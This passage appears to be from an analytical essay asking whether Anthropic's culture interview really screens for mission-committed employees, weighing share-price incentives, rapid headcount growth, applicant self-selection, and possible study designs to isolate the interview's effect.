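If every recruit takes the culture interview, the people Amodei doubts all passed it. Either the interview lets through more people with the wrong motives than he would like, or he is worried about people with mixed motives, which nearly everyone must have. The Next Web reports that critics online said people join Anthropic for the money because it pays the most. Axios adds motives that are harder to classify, such as access to computing power, influence over what gets built and, according to one recruiter, "some ego about changing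 the world". Interviewers and candidates could both easily mistake that ego for commitment to the mission.

### Shares and growth

Anthropic's share price gives employees a strong reason to stay whether or not they share its mission. Technology companies usually hand over shares in stages, so employees who leave early give some up, and they lose more as the price rises. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in early 2025 and $1.35 trillion after its listing in November 2026, when the average employee's stake was worth over $40 million.

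Employees who turn down a competitor's offer may be committed to the mission, or they may expect to do well financially by staying. In 2025 Meta was offering some AI researchers packages of $100 million, and Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei was proud of the staff who refused and thought their loyalty couldn't be bought. But an employee who held $5 million of Anthropic shares in early 2025 would have had something like $100 million by the listing, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Fore cites an estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, were worth over $100 million at that point. Staff couldn't have known this when Meta made its offers, and some surely refused on principle, but others may have been betting that their shares would rise.

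The share price can't explain all of SignalFire's result, because most of the rise came after 2024. It could explain more of Zeki's figures and of anything measured since.

Anthropic has also grown too quickly for anyone to know yet whether most of its staff will stay for two years. It had about 3,000 employees in May 2026 and 5,300 when it listed in November. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investor Paul Kedrosky estimated median staff tenure at roughly nine months. This is not a company figure, but it fits the headcounts. Employees who joined in the summer of 2026 won't reach two years until 2028.

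The newer staff also do different work. According to Nolan, the early employees came mostly from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. SignalFire (2026) found that the leading AI companies had come to resemble big technology firms in sales, marketing and design, and employed proportionally more people in recruitment, finance and law. The retention of safety researchers hired in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of whether accountants hired in 2026 share the mission.

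Kedrosky also pointed out that newer employees got their shares at much higher prices than early ones did. They have less of a windfall to protect, so if they stay, it will be slightly stronger evidence that they share the mission. The listing may also test the early employees. On the first day of trading, Palazzolo raised the possibility that staff would leave in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Those who could sell their shares and retire but keep working probably like something about the job. Departures will be harder to interpret, since some people may leave to spend their money on AI safety.

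### Applicants who already agree

A company known for its mission attracts people who share it. If 80% of Anthropic's qualified applicants were committed to AI safety, choosing among them by lottery would produce a workforce that was about 80% committed, and visitors would wrongly credit the interview.

Amodei habitually has recruits tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, which is good evidence that some people care about its mission before they are hired. He explained in November 2026 that many had joined because Anthropic was known for "some responsible or positive practice". Their reason for choosing the company didn't depend on what an interviewer thought of them, and Amodei's habit wouldn't make sense if candidates were indifferent to such practices until they arrived. It doesn't show how common these recruits are, because Amodei was describing people who gave a reason he liked,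 and a new employee is unlikely to tell the chief executive that they joined for the shares.

Self-selection can also weaken. Some prominent figures in AI safety broke with Anthropic before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If such researchers stop applying while the share price attracts other people, the workforce will become less committed to the mission, even if the interviewers are as skilled as before. Amodei's doubts, if the reports are right, could be a sign of this.

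### A comparison that would isolate the interview

To measure what the culture interview adds, Anthropic would have to hire some people regardless of how they did in it. It could give every finalist the interview, then seal the scores of a random group who had passed everything else and offer them all jobs. A year later, outside researchers could survey the group in confidence and look at how they had behaved, for instance whether they had ever objected to a release on safety grounds, before unsealing the scores. Everyone in the group would have joined at about the same time, at similar share prices, and heard the same talks from Amodei. If those with low scores were as committed as those with high ones, the interview would be adding nothing.

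Anthropic might well refuse, because it would have to knowingly hire people its interviewers wanted to reject. An easier version would have outsiders survey finalists about their beliefs before the interview, keep the answers from the company, and check whether the people who passed had answered differently from those who failed. But many candidates wouldn't trust the promise of secrecy, and would give the researchers the same polished answers they had prepared for Anthropic.

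OpenAI's pilot of a mission interview in marketing and human resources makes a useful comparison possible. Researchers could survey people hired into those departments shortly before and after the pilot began, and do the same in departments that hadn't yet adopted the interview. Anything that affected the whole company, such as a jump in the value of its shares, should show up in both groups, so an extra change in marketing and human resources would probably be due to the interview. The samples would be small, but this comparison could also detect any effect from people hearing about the interview and deciding not to apply. The other two comparisons would miss this because they start with people who have already reached the final round.
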